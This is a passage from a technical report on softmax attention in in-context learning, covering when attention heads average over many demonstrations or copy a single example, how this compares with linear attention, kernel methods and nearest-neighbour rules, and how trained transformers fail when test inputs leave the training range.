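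Training two heads on this task therefore moves the model away from predictions dominated by a single example. The proof of the approximation allows $g$ to grow to order $\sqrt{\log n/d}$, which corresponds to a score scale of order $\sqrt{\log n}$. The freezing threshold grows at the same rate. However, He and colleagues' comparison with gradient descent requires much smaller scores. For $g$ below roughly $1/(\sqrt d \log n)$, they bound the difference between the two predictions by a multiple of $gd$, up to logarithmic factors.

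Softmax attention also has an advantage over the linear layer because it automatically divides by the number of demonstrations. He and colleagues trained both kinds of model on 40 demonstrations and tested them on 10 to 100. The softmax models kept improving as prompts got longer, while the linear model's error began to rise beyond 40 demonstrations.

### Long prompts of Gaussian inputs

Softmax attention can also produce a linear prediction when the scores are large. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (Boursier and Boyer, 2026) studies prompts so long that the demonstrations represent the whole distribution of inputs. If that distribution is Gaussian, the head's output is a linear function of the query.

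Take a linear function $f(x) = w \cdot x$, Gaussian inputs with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, and scores $x_i^\top M x$. As $n$ grows, the softmax average of the labels tends to

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{z^\top M x}\; w\cdot z\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{z^\top M x}\big]},$$

where $z$ is a random input. Weighting by the exponential amounts to multiplying the density of the inputs by $e^{z^\top Mx}$. Completing the square shows what this does to a Gaussian:

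$$e^{-\frac12 z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z}\; e^{z^\top M x} \;\propto\; e^{-\frac12 (z - \Sigma M x)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \Sigma M x)} .$$

The result is a Gaussian with the same covariance, but its centre has moved from zero to $\Sigma M x$. Statisticians call this operation tilting. The average of a linear function over any Gaussian is its value at the centre, so

$$\hat y \;\to\; w \cdot \Sigma M x .$$

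If $M = \Sigma^{-1}$, the head predicts $w \cdot x$ exactly. Linear attention has the same limit, which the average label doesn't affect because that average tends to zero.

The head can do this without any demonstrations near the query. The tilted inputs are spread as widely as the original ones, so in high dimensions nearly all of them are far from the query and their labels differ greatly from the correct one. The prediction is accurate because the deviations on opposite sides of the centre cancel. If the function were curved, the deviations would not cancel, and the head would return a blurred version of it.

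The shape of the input distribution also matters. Suppose each component of the inputs is uniform between −1 and 1, as in von Oswald and colleagues' experiments. If $t$ is the corresponding component of $Mx$, the weighted average of the inputs in that component is $\coth t - 1/t$. This is close to $t/3$ for small $t$, but it is only 0.67 at $t = 3$ and never exceeds 1, so the output departs from a linear function as the scores grow.

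A fixed matrix $M$ can also correct for only one covariance. Barnfield, Sen and Sur (2026), in *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning*, consider the case where both the input covariance and the coefficients change from prompt to prompt. They prove that no single attention layer, linear or softmax, converges to the best predictor in this case, however long the prompt is and however many heads the layer has. Least squares can handle these prompts because it computes a new inverse from each one, and the well-chosen gradient step that a single attention layer can take doesn't replace that inverse.

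### How long the prompt must be

Boursier and Boyer bound the expected squared difference between the outputs for a finite and an infinite prompt. For inputs of ordinary spread, the bound is proportional to $\ln n / n^{c}$, where the exponent $c$ depends on the dimension and the weights and may be small. For a fixed query, their high-probability bound is proportional to $e^{4s^2}/n$. This bound guarantees convergence but greatly overstates the number of demonstrations needed when the scores are large.

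For Gaussian inputs without label noise, we can calculate the variance of the output directly. To leading order it is

$$\frac{e^{s^2}}{n}\,\big(\lVert w\rVert_\Sigma^2 + \hat y_\infty^2\big),$$

where $\lVert w\rVert_\Sigma^2 = w^\top \Sigma w$ is the variance of the labels and $\hat y_\infty$ is the infinite-prompt prediction. The effective number of examples appears again, as $n e^{-s^2}$. The formula is reliable when $n$ is well above $e^{s^2}$. The head can still average over many examples in somewhat shorter prompts, but below $e^{s^2/2}$ it freezes.

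| Route to a linear prediction | Inputs | Scores | Prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small scores, two opposite heads | Any distribution | All well below 1 | Any |
| Long prompt | Gaussian with mean zero | Any fixed scale | Well above $e^{s^2/2}$ |

In Boursier and Boyer's five-dimensional experiments, softmax and linear attention with the same random initial weights gave more similar outputs as the prompts grew longer. After training, the linear model had the lower error at every prompt length, and the gap narrowed as $n$ increased. The formula from He and colleagues would predict this for a single softmax head, because its random error is 2.7 times as large at the optimum.

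Boursier and Boyer also prove that gradient-based training on long enough prompts brings a softmax layer's error as close as desired to the best possible value. The proof doesn't give the required length. It also doesn't establish whether training on short prompts leads to large scores or a large output multiplier, which determines whether the head averages at those lengths.

### From regression to dominance in one example

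This report's own calculation, which follows, combines the long-prompt limit with the freezing threshold for a prompt of 100 demonstrations with 20-dimensional inputs. The inputs are standard Gaussian, the function is linear and noiseless, and the scores are $g\,x_i \cdot x$. The query has the typical length $\sqrt{20} = 4.47$, so the score scale is $s = g\sqrt{20}$.

In an infinitely long prompt, this head returns $g\,w\cdot x$. Multiplying the output by $1/g$ then gives the correct label for any positive $g$, so $g = 0.2$ with a multiplier of 5 works as well as $g = 1$ with no multiplier. With 100 demonstrations, the two settings behave very differently.

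| $g$ | Score scale $s$ | Behaviour with 100 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.22 | About 95 effective examples |
| 0.2 | 0.89 | About 45 effective examples |
| 0.68 | 3.0 | Freezing threshold |
| 1 | 4.5 | One example has over half the weight in about 40 per cent of prompts |
| 2.7 | 12 | One example has over 90 per cent of the weight in about half of prompts |

At $g = 0.05$, the largest of the 100 scores is typically about 0.6. The first-order expansion replaces $e^{0.6} = 1.8$ with 1.6, which is a fair approximation. At $g = 0.2$, the largest score is about 2.2, and the expansion replaces $e^{2.2} = 9.0$ with 3.2. The small-score argument therefore fails for the examples with the largest weights, but the head still averages over $100\,e^{-0.8} \approx 45$ effective examples, so its output is still a noisy version of the long-prompt limit.

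At $g = 1$, the limit is exactly the right answer, but the prompt is far too short to reach it. The score scale is above the freezing threshold, so a few labels determine the prediction. Raising the threshold to this score scale would take $e^{s^2/2} = e^{10}$, or about 22,000, demonstrations, and even then a few examples would share most of the weight. Based on a rough count of the highest scores, reaching 45 effective examples, as at $g = 0.2$, would take several million demonstrations.

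The last two rows of the table use the large-$n$ formulas from the section on context length, so their percentages are approximate for a prompt of 100. Between $g = 0.68$ and $g = 2.7$, the head usually neither computes a regression on all the demonstrations nor copies one label.

We can also compare the errors, as shares of the label variance:

| Predictor | Unexplained share of label variance |
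|---|---|
| Least squares | 0 |
| One gradient step, best learning rate | 0.17 |
| One softmax head, best $g$ and multiplier | About 0.35 |
| Always predicting zero | 1 |
| Copying the label with the highest score | About 1.15 |

The figure for one softmax head comes from He and colleagues' approximation, whose optimum in 20 dimensions is at $g = 0.22$. Copying is worse than predicting zero because the copied demonstration has a component of only about 2.5 along the query's direction, compared with the query's length of 4.47, and its other 19 components are unrelated to the query. Training a head on this task alone would therefore favor small scores.

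### Kernel gradient descent for classification

Linear regression works better when attention spreads its weight across the demonstrations, because every demonstration carries information about the same coefficients. In classification, the label may depend on where an input lies, so sharper attention can help. *Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) describes softmax attention in this setting as a different kind of gradient step.

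They represent each label $y_i$ as a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A linear classifier computes one number per class from the input, and a final softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. After one gradient step from zero on the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification, the class numbers follow the same formula as in regression, so linear attention can compute them. Gradient descent can also work with a kernel, a measure of similarity $k(x_i, x)$ that takes the place of the dot product and allows curved boundaries between classes. One step of kernel gradient descent gives

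$$\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i k(x_i, x)\, y_i .$$

With a Gaussian kernel and inputs of length 1, softmax attention computes the same sum, except that it divides by the total of the kernel values. Dragutinović and colleagues interpret this division as a learning rate that adapts to the prompt. It is small when many demonstrations lie near the query and large when few do. Training sets the width of the kernel and an overall multiplier, while the linear layer has only a learning rate.

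Their task places five class vectors at random on a sphere and gives each input the class of the nearest one. With 100 demonstrations in five dimensions, the predictions of a trained softmax layer closely matched those of the formula with the best width and multiplier. In most training runs, the layer learned to favour the classes of demonstrations similar to the query. In some, it instead learned to put attention on the most distant demonstrations and rule out their classes.

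Linear attention had difficulty with classes that occupied a narrow arc of a circle. Dot products change little over short distances, so many nearby inputs from a neighbouring class could outweigh even a demonstration identical to the query. A softmax with a narrow kernel reduces the influence of those neighbours.

Dragutinović and colleagues then tested the two advantages of softmax attention separately. With the kernel width fixed at a poor value, the adaptive learning rate helped little. With the best width and a constant learning rate, kernel gradient descent was about as accurate as the full softmax layer, but its loss was higher because it assigned lower probability to its correct answers. The kernel width therefore accounts for most of the improvement in accuracy, while the adaptive rate mainly increases confidence.

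Kernel gradient descent, like the broad definition of regression in the first section, includes copying as the case of a very narrow kernel. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that one step of kernel gradient descent is equivalent to kernel smoothing. They argue that the two descriptions differ in deeper models, where later layers can work on the residuals.

For example, suppose two demonstrations have labels 1 and 0, and the kernel value is 0.5 between their inputs and 1 between each input and itself. At the first input, a kernel smoother predicts $1/(1 + 0.5) \approx 0.67$. With a suitable learning rate, repeated steps of kernel gradient descent on the squared error make that prediction converge to 1, because each step corrects the error left by the previous step.

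## When copying one example is the best prediction, and what training selects

Copying the label with the highest score is worse than always predicting zero when the function is linear, the inputs have 20 dimensions and the prompt contains 100 demonstrations. On some other tasks, no predictor does better than copying. Whether copying is best depends on how noisy the labels are and how much information the other demonstrations provide about the query's label.

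### Label noise against distance

Suppose each label is $y_i = f(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$, where the noise terms are independent with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. If a predictor averages the labels of the $k$ nearest demonstrations, its expected squared distance from $f(x)$, for given inputs, is

$$\Big(f(x) - \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k f(x_i)\Big)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}.$$

The two terms are the squared bias and the variance, and they follow from formulas in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024). A larger $k$ averages out more noise but includes demonstrations farther away, where $f$ may differ.

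The same variance formula holds for a single softmax head, with the effective number of examples in place of $k$. The attention weights do not depend on the labels, so label noise adds $\sigma^2\sum_i a_i^2 = \sigma^2/N_{\text{eff}}$ to the variance of the prediction. A head that copies one label has $N_{\text{eff}} = 1$, so its prediction carries the full noise variance $\sigma^2$.

For example, let the demonstrations cover a disc of radius 1 evenly, with the query near the centre. The $k$ nearest demonstrations then lie within a squared distance of about $k/n$. If $f$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the error is at most about

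$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{L^2 k}{n},$$

which is smallest at $k = \sigma\sqrt n/L$. With $L = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, this gives:

| Demonstrations | Best $k$ | Error bound at best $k$ | Error bound for copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.002 | 0.0101 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0100 |

By this bound, copying is the best choice only up to $(L/\sigma)^2 = 100$ demonstrations. Longer prompts bring the nearest input closer to the query but don't reduce the noise in its label. If $f$ is continuous, the copier's error tends to $\sigma^2$, while the error of a suitable average tends to zero. When error is measured against a new noisy label at the query, the copier's error tends to $2\sigma^2$, and even the best possible predictor has an error of $\sigma^2$, which *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) calls irreducible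 noise.

*On k-nearest-neighbor regression in metric spaces* (2026) gives an extreme case in which every label is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. The correct prediction is then zero everywhere, and averaging $k$ neighbours has a mean squared error of exactly $1/k$ for any number of examples $n$. The paper also proves that, under mild conditions, the nearest neighbour's label converges to the correct answer when the labels have no noise.

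Classification follows the same pattern. In an example from *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), the correct class is the same everywhere, but one training label in ten is wrong. Copying one example's label then gives the wrong class 10 per cent of the time, however many examples there are. A majority vote of the three nearest examples is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time, and the errors disappear only if the number of voters $k$ grows with the number of examples $n$.

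### When the other labels are no help

A lack of noise is not enough to make copying the best choice. If $f$ is linear near the query and two neighbours lie on opposite sides of it, their deviations from $f(x)$ partly cancel. For inputs spread evenly in $D$ dimensions, the expected squared distance to the second neighbour is $1 + 2/D$ times that to the first, and their directions are independent. Averaging the two labels therefore multiplies the copier's expected squared error by

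$$\frac{1 + (1 + 2/D)}{4} = \frac{1 + 1/D}{2}.$$

In one dimension the two methods tie. In 20 dimensions, the second label nearly halves the error, although it comes from farther away.

Copying wins when the function changes so fast that the second neighbour's label has nothing to do with the query's. Collins and colleagues describe a function that is constant within a cell around each demonstration and takes that demonstration's value there. Let these values be independent with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, and add label noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Averaging $k$ labels, including the relevant one, then has an expected squared error of

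$$\tau^2\Big(1 - \frac1k\Big) + \frac{\sigma^2}{k} = \tau^2 - \frac{\tau^2 - \sigma^2}{k}.$$

If $\sigma^2 < \tau^2$, the best $k$ is 1. If the noise is larger, averaging more labels is better, because the average moves towards zero. A model that can rescale its output does better than either by predicting $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ times the nearest label. Its prediction then depends mainly on one demonstration at any noise level, although when the noise is large the output is much smaller in magnitude than that demonstration's label.

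### Attention windows that fit the training tasks

By changing the score scale, training can widen or narrow the neighbourhood over which a softmax head averages, even though the head has no parameter $k$. Collins and colleagues asked which scale minimises the expected training error. Their inputs are uniform on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, so the head is a kernel smoother, and they fix its output multiplier at 1. They study affine functions (linear plus a constant) and bent functions, which have a different slope on each side of a random plane. No slope exceeds $L$.

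They prove that the best matrix $M$ is a multiple $\beta$ of the identity. For bent functions, up to constants that depend on $d$,

$$\Big(\frac{nL^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)^{1/(d+2)} \lesssim \beta \lesssim \Big(\frac{nL^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)^{2/(d+2)} .$$

Steeper functions and longer prompts narrow the window, and label noise widens it. The affine case has similar bounds with different exponents.

A rough count explains the upper exponent. The window has a radius of about $\beta^{-1/2}$ and contains about $n\beta^{-(d-1)/2}$ demonstrations, so the variance is about $\sigma^2\beta^{(d-1)/2}/n$. The bias matters mainly for queries close enough to the bend for the window to cross it. They make up a share of about $\beta^{-1/2}$ of all queries, and their squared bias is about $L^2/\beta$. The total error is therefore roughly

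$$L^2\beta^{-3/2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\beta^{(d-1)/2},$$

and the two terms balance when $\beta^{(d+2)/2}$ is proportional to $nL^2/\sigma^2$.

Bruno and colleagues showed that, on a sphere, the nearest key takes all the weight only if $\beta$ grows faster than $n^{2/(d-1)}$. At a fixed noise level and steepness, the best $\beta$ grows no faster than $n^{2/(d+2)}$, which is too slow for copying. The number of demonstrations in the window therefore grows at least as fast as $n^{3/(d+2)}$. With $d = 5$, a prompt a hundred times as long has at least about seven times as many demonstrations in the window. A head trained separately for each prompt length would thus move away from single-example dominance as prompts get longer, unless the noise shrinks too.

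Collins and colleagues checked the direction of each effect by training heads in five dimensions, mostly with 20 demonstrations and a noise standard deviation of 0.01. The norm of $M$ rose with the steepness of the functions. It grew more slowly during training when the labels were noisier and faster when the prompts were longer. The same trends appeared for functions of the form $\cos(L\,w\cdot x)$, which the theorem does not cover.

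The trained heads learned little about the functions beyond the distance over which labels stay similar, so a window that fits one family of functions can fail on another if the steepness differs. In tests with 200 demonstrations, heads trained on affine, bent or cosine functions did about equally well on all three families when the steepness was the same. On cosines with $L = 1$, a head trained on affine functions of that steepness worked well, but heads trained on cosines with $L = 0.1$ or $L = 10$ had much larger errors. The window learned at $L = 0.1$ is too wide for the new functions, and the one learned at $L = 10$ is too narrow to average out the noise.

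Linear attention has no adjustable window, and its output changes sign when the query does, while a bent function such as $|w \cdot x|$ keeps its sign. As a result, linear attention's error on the bent family is proportional to $L^2$, no matter how long the prompt is.

Training can also change the window's shape. If the labels depend on only a few directions of the input, the best $M$ ignores the others. Collins and colleagues prove this for linear functions, either without label noise or with only two demonstrations. In experiments with ten-dimensional inputs and two relevant directions, softmax heads also learned those directions for quadratic and cosine functions. Distances are then measured in two dimensions instead of ten, so useful neighbours are much closer.

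In deeper models, training can change the kind of weighting as well as its width. *Transformers as Adaptive Kernel Learners across Tasks for In-Context Learning* (Shen, Cloninger and colleagues, 2026) compared the last layer's attention scores with the ideal weights for linear and nonlinear functions that depend on only a few directions of the input. The scores correlated strongly with least-squares weights for the linear functions, and with a Gaussian kernel that measures distance only along those directions for the nonlinear ones.

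Collins and colleagues' result for affine functions depends partly on the fixed output multiplier. A head that cannot magnify its output needs fairly large scores to reproduce a slope, unlike the heads in He and colleagues' two-head models.

### Gradient descent to the nearest-neighbour rule

A theorem about the best score scale doesn't establish whether gradient descent finds it. *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) answers this question for a task where copying is exactly right. The inputs and the query are independent and uniform on the unit sphere. The labels are $+1$ or $-1$, have mean zero and are uncorrelated, and the target is the nearest demonstration's label. This is the cell function without noise, so averaging $k$ labels leaves an error of $1 - 1/k$.

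The model is one softmax layer with a fixed value matrix. The query has its own position with an empty label, and a strongly negative initial score keeps attention away from that position. All other weights start at zero. The loss is not convex, so gradient descent could stop at a poor solution. But rotating all the inputs does not change the task, and this symmetry keeps $M$ a multiple $\beta$ of the identity throughout training. Training therefore changes only two numbers, $\beta$ and the score of the empty position.

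Li and colleagues prove that $\beta$ grows without limit, at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps, and that attention to the empty position vanishes. The loss tends to zero if the initial negative score is strong enough and the number of demonstrations is at least of order $\sqrt d\log d$. The theorem gives no rate for the training loss, but the loss probably falls slowly, because at any finite $\beta$ the head still fails when two neighbours with opposite labels are almost equally close to the query, and the share of such prompts shrinks only in proportion to $1/\beta$.

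The rate is better if the test prompts avoid near-ties. Suppose every demonstration with a different label has a squared distance from the query at least $\delta$ larger than the nearest one's. On the unit sphere, this is a difference of $\delta/2$ in the dot product, so each such rival has at most $e^{-\beta\delta/2}$ times the nearest demonstration's weight. If $\beta$ grows as $c\ln T$ after $T$ steps, the $n$ demonstrations together contribute at most about $nT^{-c\delta/2}$. Squaring this gives the form of Li and colleagues' bound on the expected squared difference from the nearest label:

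$$R^2 n^2\, T^{-c\delta} + R^2\, P(\text{margin below } \delta),$$

up to a constant factor, where $R$ is the largest possible label in absolute size and $c$ depends on $n$ and $d$.

This bound holds under distribution shift, for test inputs with any distribution on the sphere, even if they depend on one another and on the labels. But it compares the model with the nearest-neighbour rule, which may be the wrong rule for the new task. If the test labels are noisy or come from a linear function, the trained head still copies the nearest example's label and has the error of the nearest-neighbour rule.

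Li and colleagues' experiments used random initial weights and small batches, which the theorem does not cover. With 16 to 64 demonstrations in 8 or 16 dimensions, the training loss still fell towards zero, though more slowly for longer prompts and higher dimensions. On shifted test data with a margin of 0.1, the difference between the model's predictions and those of the nearest-neighbour rule fell much faster than the training loss.

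Gradient descent can also concentrate attention on a group of matching demonstrations. Huang, Cheng and Liang (2023), in *In-Context Convergence of Transformers*, trained a softmax layer on linear functions whose inputs come from a fixed set of perpendicular unit vectors. The label of one such vector gives no information about another's, so a linear function on these inputs is a lookup table. They prove that attention moves almost entirely to the demonstrations whose input equals the query, even for vectors that rarely appear. With ten equally common vectors and 1,000 demonstrations, about 100 identical demonstrations would share the weight, so the output would equal their shared label without depending mainly on any one of them.

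### Pooling noisy examples

The examples can also be noisy. In Alemanno's model, there are $K$ hidden binary patterns, each with $N$ random entries. A head stores $M$ noisy examples of each pattern, without class labels, in which each entry is correct with probability $(1+r)/2$. The query is a fresh noisy copy of one of the patterns. The head applies one softmax step to it, scoring each stored example by $\beta$ times its dot product with the query, and keeps only the sign of each entry in the weighted average.

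The aim is to recover the hidden pattern, which the head has never stored. Alemanno measures success by the overlap, the share of correct entries minus the share of wrong ones. A single example has an overlap of about $r$. An equal vote of all $M$ examples of the right pattern has an overlap of

$$\operatorname{erf}\!\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\rho}}\Big), \qquad \rho = \frac{1-r^2}{M r^2},$$

where $\operatorname{erf}$ is the error function and $\rho$ is the noise-to-signal ratio of the vote.

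| Regime | Attention weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Crosstalk, small $\beta$ | Spread over examples of all patterns | Interference from the wrong patterns |
| Pooling, intermediate $\beta$ | Shared among the right pattern's examples, with some left over | Close to the hidden pattern |
| Memorisation, large $\beta$ | Nearly all on one example | Copy of that example |

The upper edge of the pooling window is the freezing threshold for the $M$ examples of the right pattern. Their scores have a standard deviation of $\beta\sqrt{N(1-r^2)}$ for a given query, and freezing sets in when this equals $\sqrt{2\ln M}$:

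$$\beta_{\text{hi}} = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln M}{N(1-r^2)}} .$$

The lower edge comes from the other patterns. Examples of the right pattern have a mean score of $\beta N r^2$, and the rest have a mean score of zero. All the wrong patterns together therefore have about $(K-1)e^{-\beta N r^2}$ times the weight of the right one. They are unrelated to each other and largely cancel, so their noise-to-signal ratio is only about $(1+\rho)(K-1)e^{-2\beta N r^2}$. The lower edge is where this equals $\rho$, the noise of the vote itself:

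$$\beta_{\text{lo}} = \frac{1}{2Nr^2}\,\ln\frac{(K-1)(1+\rho)}{\rho}.$$

For 100 patterns of 1,000 entries, with 16 examples each and $r = 0.49$, the window runs from 0.013 to 0.085. In simulations of this case, the overlap was highest at about 1.4 times the lower edge. The right pattern had only about half the weight there, but the other half did little harm because it was spread thinly over the other 99 patterns. Raising $\beta$ further would remove this interference but also reduce the number of examples in the vote.

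Alemanno simulated three cases with 100 patterns of 1,000 entries:

| Examples per pattern | Overlap of one example | Equal vote, in theory | Best simulated output | Simulated output at large $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

At large $\beta$ the head returns one stored example, so the other examples no longer help. The output is slightly better than a typical example because the example closest to the query tends to be less noisy. The overlap formula was accurate to within 0.06 while more than half the examples shared the weight, but it was up to 0.13 too high after freezing.

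The temperature needs less precise tuning when patterns are larger. The lower edge of the useful temperature range falls roughly as $1/N$ and the upper edge as $1/\sqrt N$, so the ratio of upper to lower grows roughly as $\sqrt N$. In simulations with 16 examples per pattern, the upper edge was four times the lower one at 250 entries and ten times at 4,000. Repeating the attention step narrows the useful range. When Alemanno fed the output back as a new query until it stopped changing, the head recovered the hidden pattern only for $\rho$ below about 0.06. At higher $\rho$, it ended on a stored example.

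### Why copying does better on real pictures

Alemanno then stored 256 black-and-white pictures per class from fashion-MNIST and from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The head assigned each test picture to the class with the largest total attention weight.

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| $\beta$ at best accuracy, relative to $\beta_{\text{hi}}$ | 2.4 | 2.3 |
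| Effective examples within the correct class | About 3 | About 10 |
| Accuracy of the nearest class prototype | 0.71 | 0.62 |

Accuracy peaked beyond the freezing threshold, where pooling had already lost much of its benefit for the simulated patterns. This is because a single prototype describes a class of real pictures poorly. A class contains clusters of similar pictures, such as different ways of writing the same digit, and averaging over the whole class blurs them together. At a few times $\beta_{\text{hi}}$, the head averages a few pictures from the query's own cluster. The overlap with the class prototype still peaked inside the pooling window on both datasets, so classification and prototype recovery work best at different temperatures.

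Copying also causes less error in classification, because the class of a stored picture is rarely wrong, while a stored noisy pattern has many wrong entries. On MNIST, using only the closest picture was as accurate as using the best temperature. On fashion-MNIST, the best temperature was 0.03 more accurate, a difference within the variation between the three samples.

### When the training objective favours copying

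In a last experiment, Alemanno used gradient descent to train the head's keys and temperature to reconstruct each training example from a corrupted version. The head had one learnable slot per training example. For examples with $r$ up to 0.5, the slots that received attention stayed close to training examples. The learned $\beta$ was between 0.55 and 2 times the freezing threshold, and exceeded the threshold for 12 of 21 datasets.

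On fresh examples, this temperature made attention too sharp to recover the hidden pattern well. The trained head's overlap with the pattern was lower than that of a head that used the raw examples as keys at their best temperature, by a median of 0.11 and by as much as 0.31. Resetting only the temperature by hand brought the trained head's overlap within 0.013 of the other head's. Training selected the sharper temperature because its target was the stored example, including the noise, and attending to that example's own slot reconstructs it best.

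### One relevant token

Averaging doesn't help in some tasks because the answer depends on one position in the sequence. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025) studies a regression task of this kind. The input is a sequence of $L$ random vectors, or tokens, and the label is the projection of one relevant token onto a hidden direction. In one version of the task, the relevant token is the one with the largest projection onto a second hidden direction. In another, the relevant token is shifted along that second direction.

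Both directions are the same in every sequence, so the model can store them in its weights. Only the position of the relevant token changes. The tokens have no labels of their own, which makes this a retrieval task rather than in-context regression.

Softmax attention is optimal here for a simple reason. Let $\chi_\ell$ be the projection of token $\ell$ onto the marking direction. Given the sequence, the probability that token $\ell$ is the relevant one is

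$$p_\ell = \frac{e^{c\chi_\ell}}{\sum_j e^{c\chi_j}},$$

where $c$ depends on the strength of the signal. The best prediction under squared error averages the labels that the tokens would give, weighted by these probabilities. A softmax head with the right directions computes exactly this. Its attention weights are then the probabilities themselves, so it concentrates on one token only as far as the signal identifies that token. Without any signal, the best weights are equal.

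Linear attention has no such solution, even with a constant added to its weights. When the relevant token always has the largest projection, the unexplained share of the label variance is

$$1 - \frac{1 + m_L^2}{L},$$

where $m_L$ is the expected maximum of $L$ standard Gaussian numbers. This share is 0.43 for three tokens, 0.66 for ten and 0.93 for a hundred. Softmax attention can bring it to zero at any length. In the version with a shifted token, both errors vanish as the signal gets stronger, but the softmax error falls exponentially and the linear one only in inverse proportion to the signal strength.

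Part of softmax attention's advantage again comes from normalisation. If there is no signal and the sequences have one, two or three tokens with equal probability, softmax attention leaves 39 per cent of the variance unexplained and linear attention leaves 50 per cent. The exponential also matters. Duranthon and colleagues replaced it with softplus, which grows only linearly for large scores, and kept the normalisation. The resulting error was between those of linear and softmax attention, and the gap to softmax widened with sequence length.

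Training appears able to reach these solutions. Duranthon and colleagues compared both types of attention on limited training data, and softmax had the lower error in every setting they tested. Optimisation from random starting weights gave errors close to their theoretical predictions. *Understanding Softmax Attention Layers* (Dohmatob, 2025) analysed the same task with the random energy model and proved that, under broad conditions, gradient descent converges to the hidden directions.

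### From uniform pooling to copying as training data grow

A head may fail to copy because it has seen too little training data. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, trained single attention layers to output the previous token at each position. A head that does this copies by position rather than by similarity. It forms the first part of an induction head, which the section on language models covers.

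Their theory assigns a probability to each attention pattern, given the training data and a preference for small weights. Two patterns compete, equal attention to all positions and attention to the previous position. To copy one of $L$ tokens, a softmax head needs a score lead that grows with $\ln L$. The preference for small weights penalises the square of this lead, so the penalty grows as $\ln^2 L$. The benefit of a better fit grows in proportion to $P/L$, where $P$ is the number of training sequences. The two balance when $P$ is of order

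$$L\ln^2 L .$$

Above this number, copying replaces equal attention as the most probable pattern. The change is abrupt and skips the patterns in between, because both patterns are local optima near the threshold. In the experiments, the switch came at about 300 training sequences, with a sudden drop in the loss. Models trained with Adam, a standard optimiser, closely matched the theory.

Linear attention changed gradually as the number of training sequences grew. With 20 sequences, the attention layer contributed nothing, and with 100 it attended to all positions equally. The copying pattern began to appear at about 300 sequences and was sharp by 800. In theory, linear attention also needs more data to copy, by a factor that grows as the square root of sequence length times vocabulary size, ignoring logarithmic terms.

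The jump is between finished models trained on different amounts of data, so it does not conflict with Li and colleagues' result that one model's score scale rises step by step during training. The theory also assumes a single, very wide layer and a fixed offset between each token and its source, so it does not show whether a head that selects demonstrations by similarity would switch from pooling to copying as abruptly.

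## What happens when inputs leave the training range

Larger inputs increase the scale of the attention scores, so a head that averages over many demonstrations in training may concentrate on a few positions when a test prompt contains larger numbers. Researchers can check whether this happens, and whether it explains the errors, by testing the model under distribution shift, where inputs or functions are drawn differently from those in training.

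### Polynomials with larger coefficients

In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim and colleagues trained a separate transformer, with 12 layers and eight heads per layer, for each degree of polynomial from 1 to 6. The polynomials were noiseless and in one variable, with inputs and coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. At test time they drew the coefficients from a range $\sigma$ times as wide but kept the input range the same. Two noiseless demonstrations determine a polynomial of degree 1, so least squares then makes no error at any $\sigma$.

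The table gives the mean squared error for degree 1, averaged over prompts with 2 to 40 demonstrations. Kernel ridge regression is least squares with a ridge penalty, using a kernel in place of the dot product.

| Predictor | $\sigma = 1$ | $\sigma = 2$ | $\sigma = 3$ | $\sigma = 5$ | $\sigma = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| Kernel smoothing, Gaussian kernel | 0.023 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.74 | 2.75 |
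| Kernel ridge regression, Gaussian kernel | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.022 | 0.057 | 0.230 |
| Kernel ridge regression, polynomial kernel | 0.00002 | 0.00009 | 0.0002 | 0.0007 | 0.0023 |
| Copying the nearest label (calculated) | 0.008 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.81 |

The kernel methods get worse only because the labels get larger. Their predictions are weighted sums of the labels, so labels ten times as large give squared errors about a hundred times as large, and the relative error stays the same. The transformer's squared error, however, rises from 0.002 per cent of the mean squared label at $\sigma = 1$ to 65 per cent at $\sigma = 10$.

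Naim and colleagues describe this rise as a cliff. The relative error is 2 per cent at $\sigma = 2$, 15 per cent at $\sigma = 3$ and 37 per cent at $\sigma = 5$, so it looks like a cliff mainly in comparison with the tiny error at $\sigma = 1$. The failure is still large and consistent, with a squared error between 29 and 38 at $\sigma = 10$ for degrees 2 to 6.

The last row of the table tests whether the transformer has fallen back on copying. With $n$ uniform inputs, the expected squared distance from the query to the nearest one is

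$$\frac{2n+14}{(n+1)(n+2)(n+3)},$$

which averages 0.024 over the prompt lengths in the test. Multiplying by the mean squared slope, $\sigma^2/3$, gives the error of copying the nearest label. At $\sigma = 10$ this is 0.81, about a thirtieth of the transformer's error. A model that had switched to copying the closest demonstration would have done far better.

An earlier comparison gave a similar result. In *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, Naim and colleagues trained a model of the same size on Gaussian inputs and coefficients. When the coefficients were ten times as large as in training, the model's squared error was 73.5, compared with 4.0 for averaging the labels of the three nearest examples.

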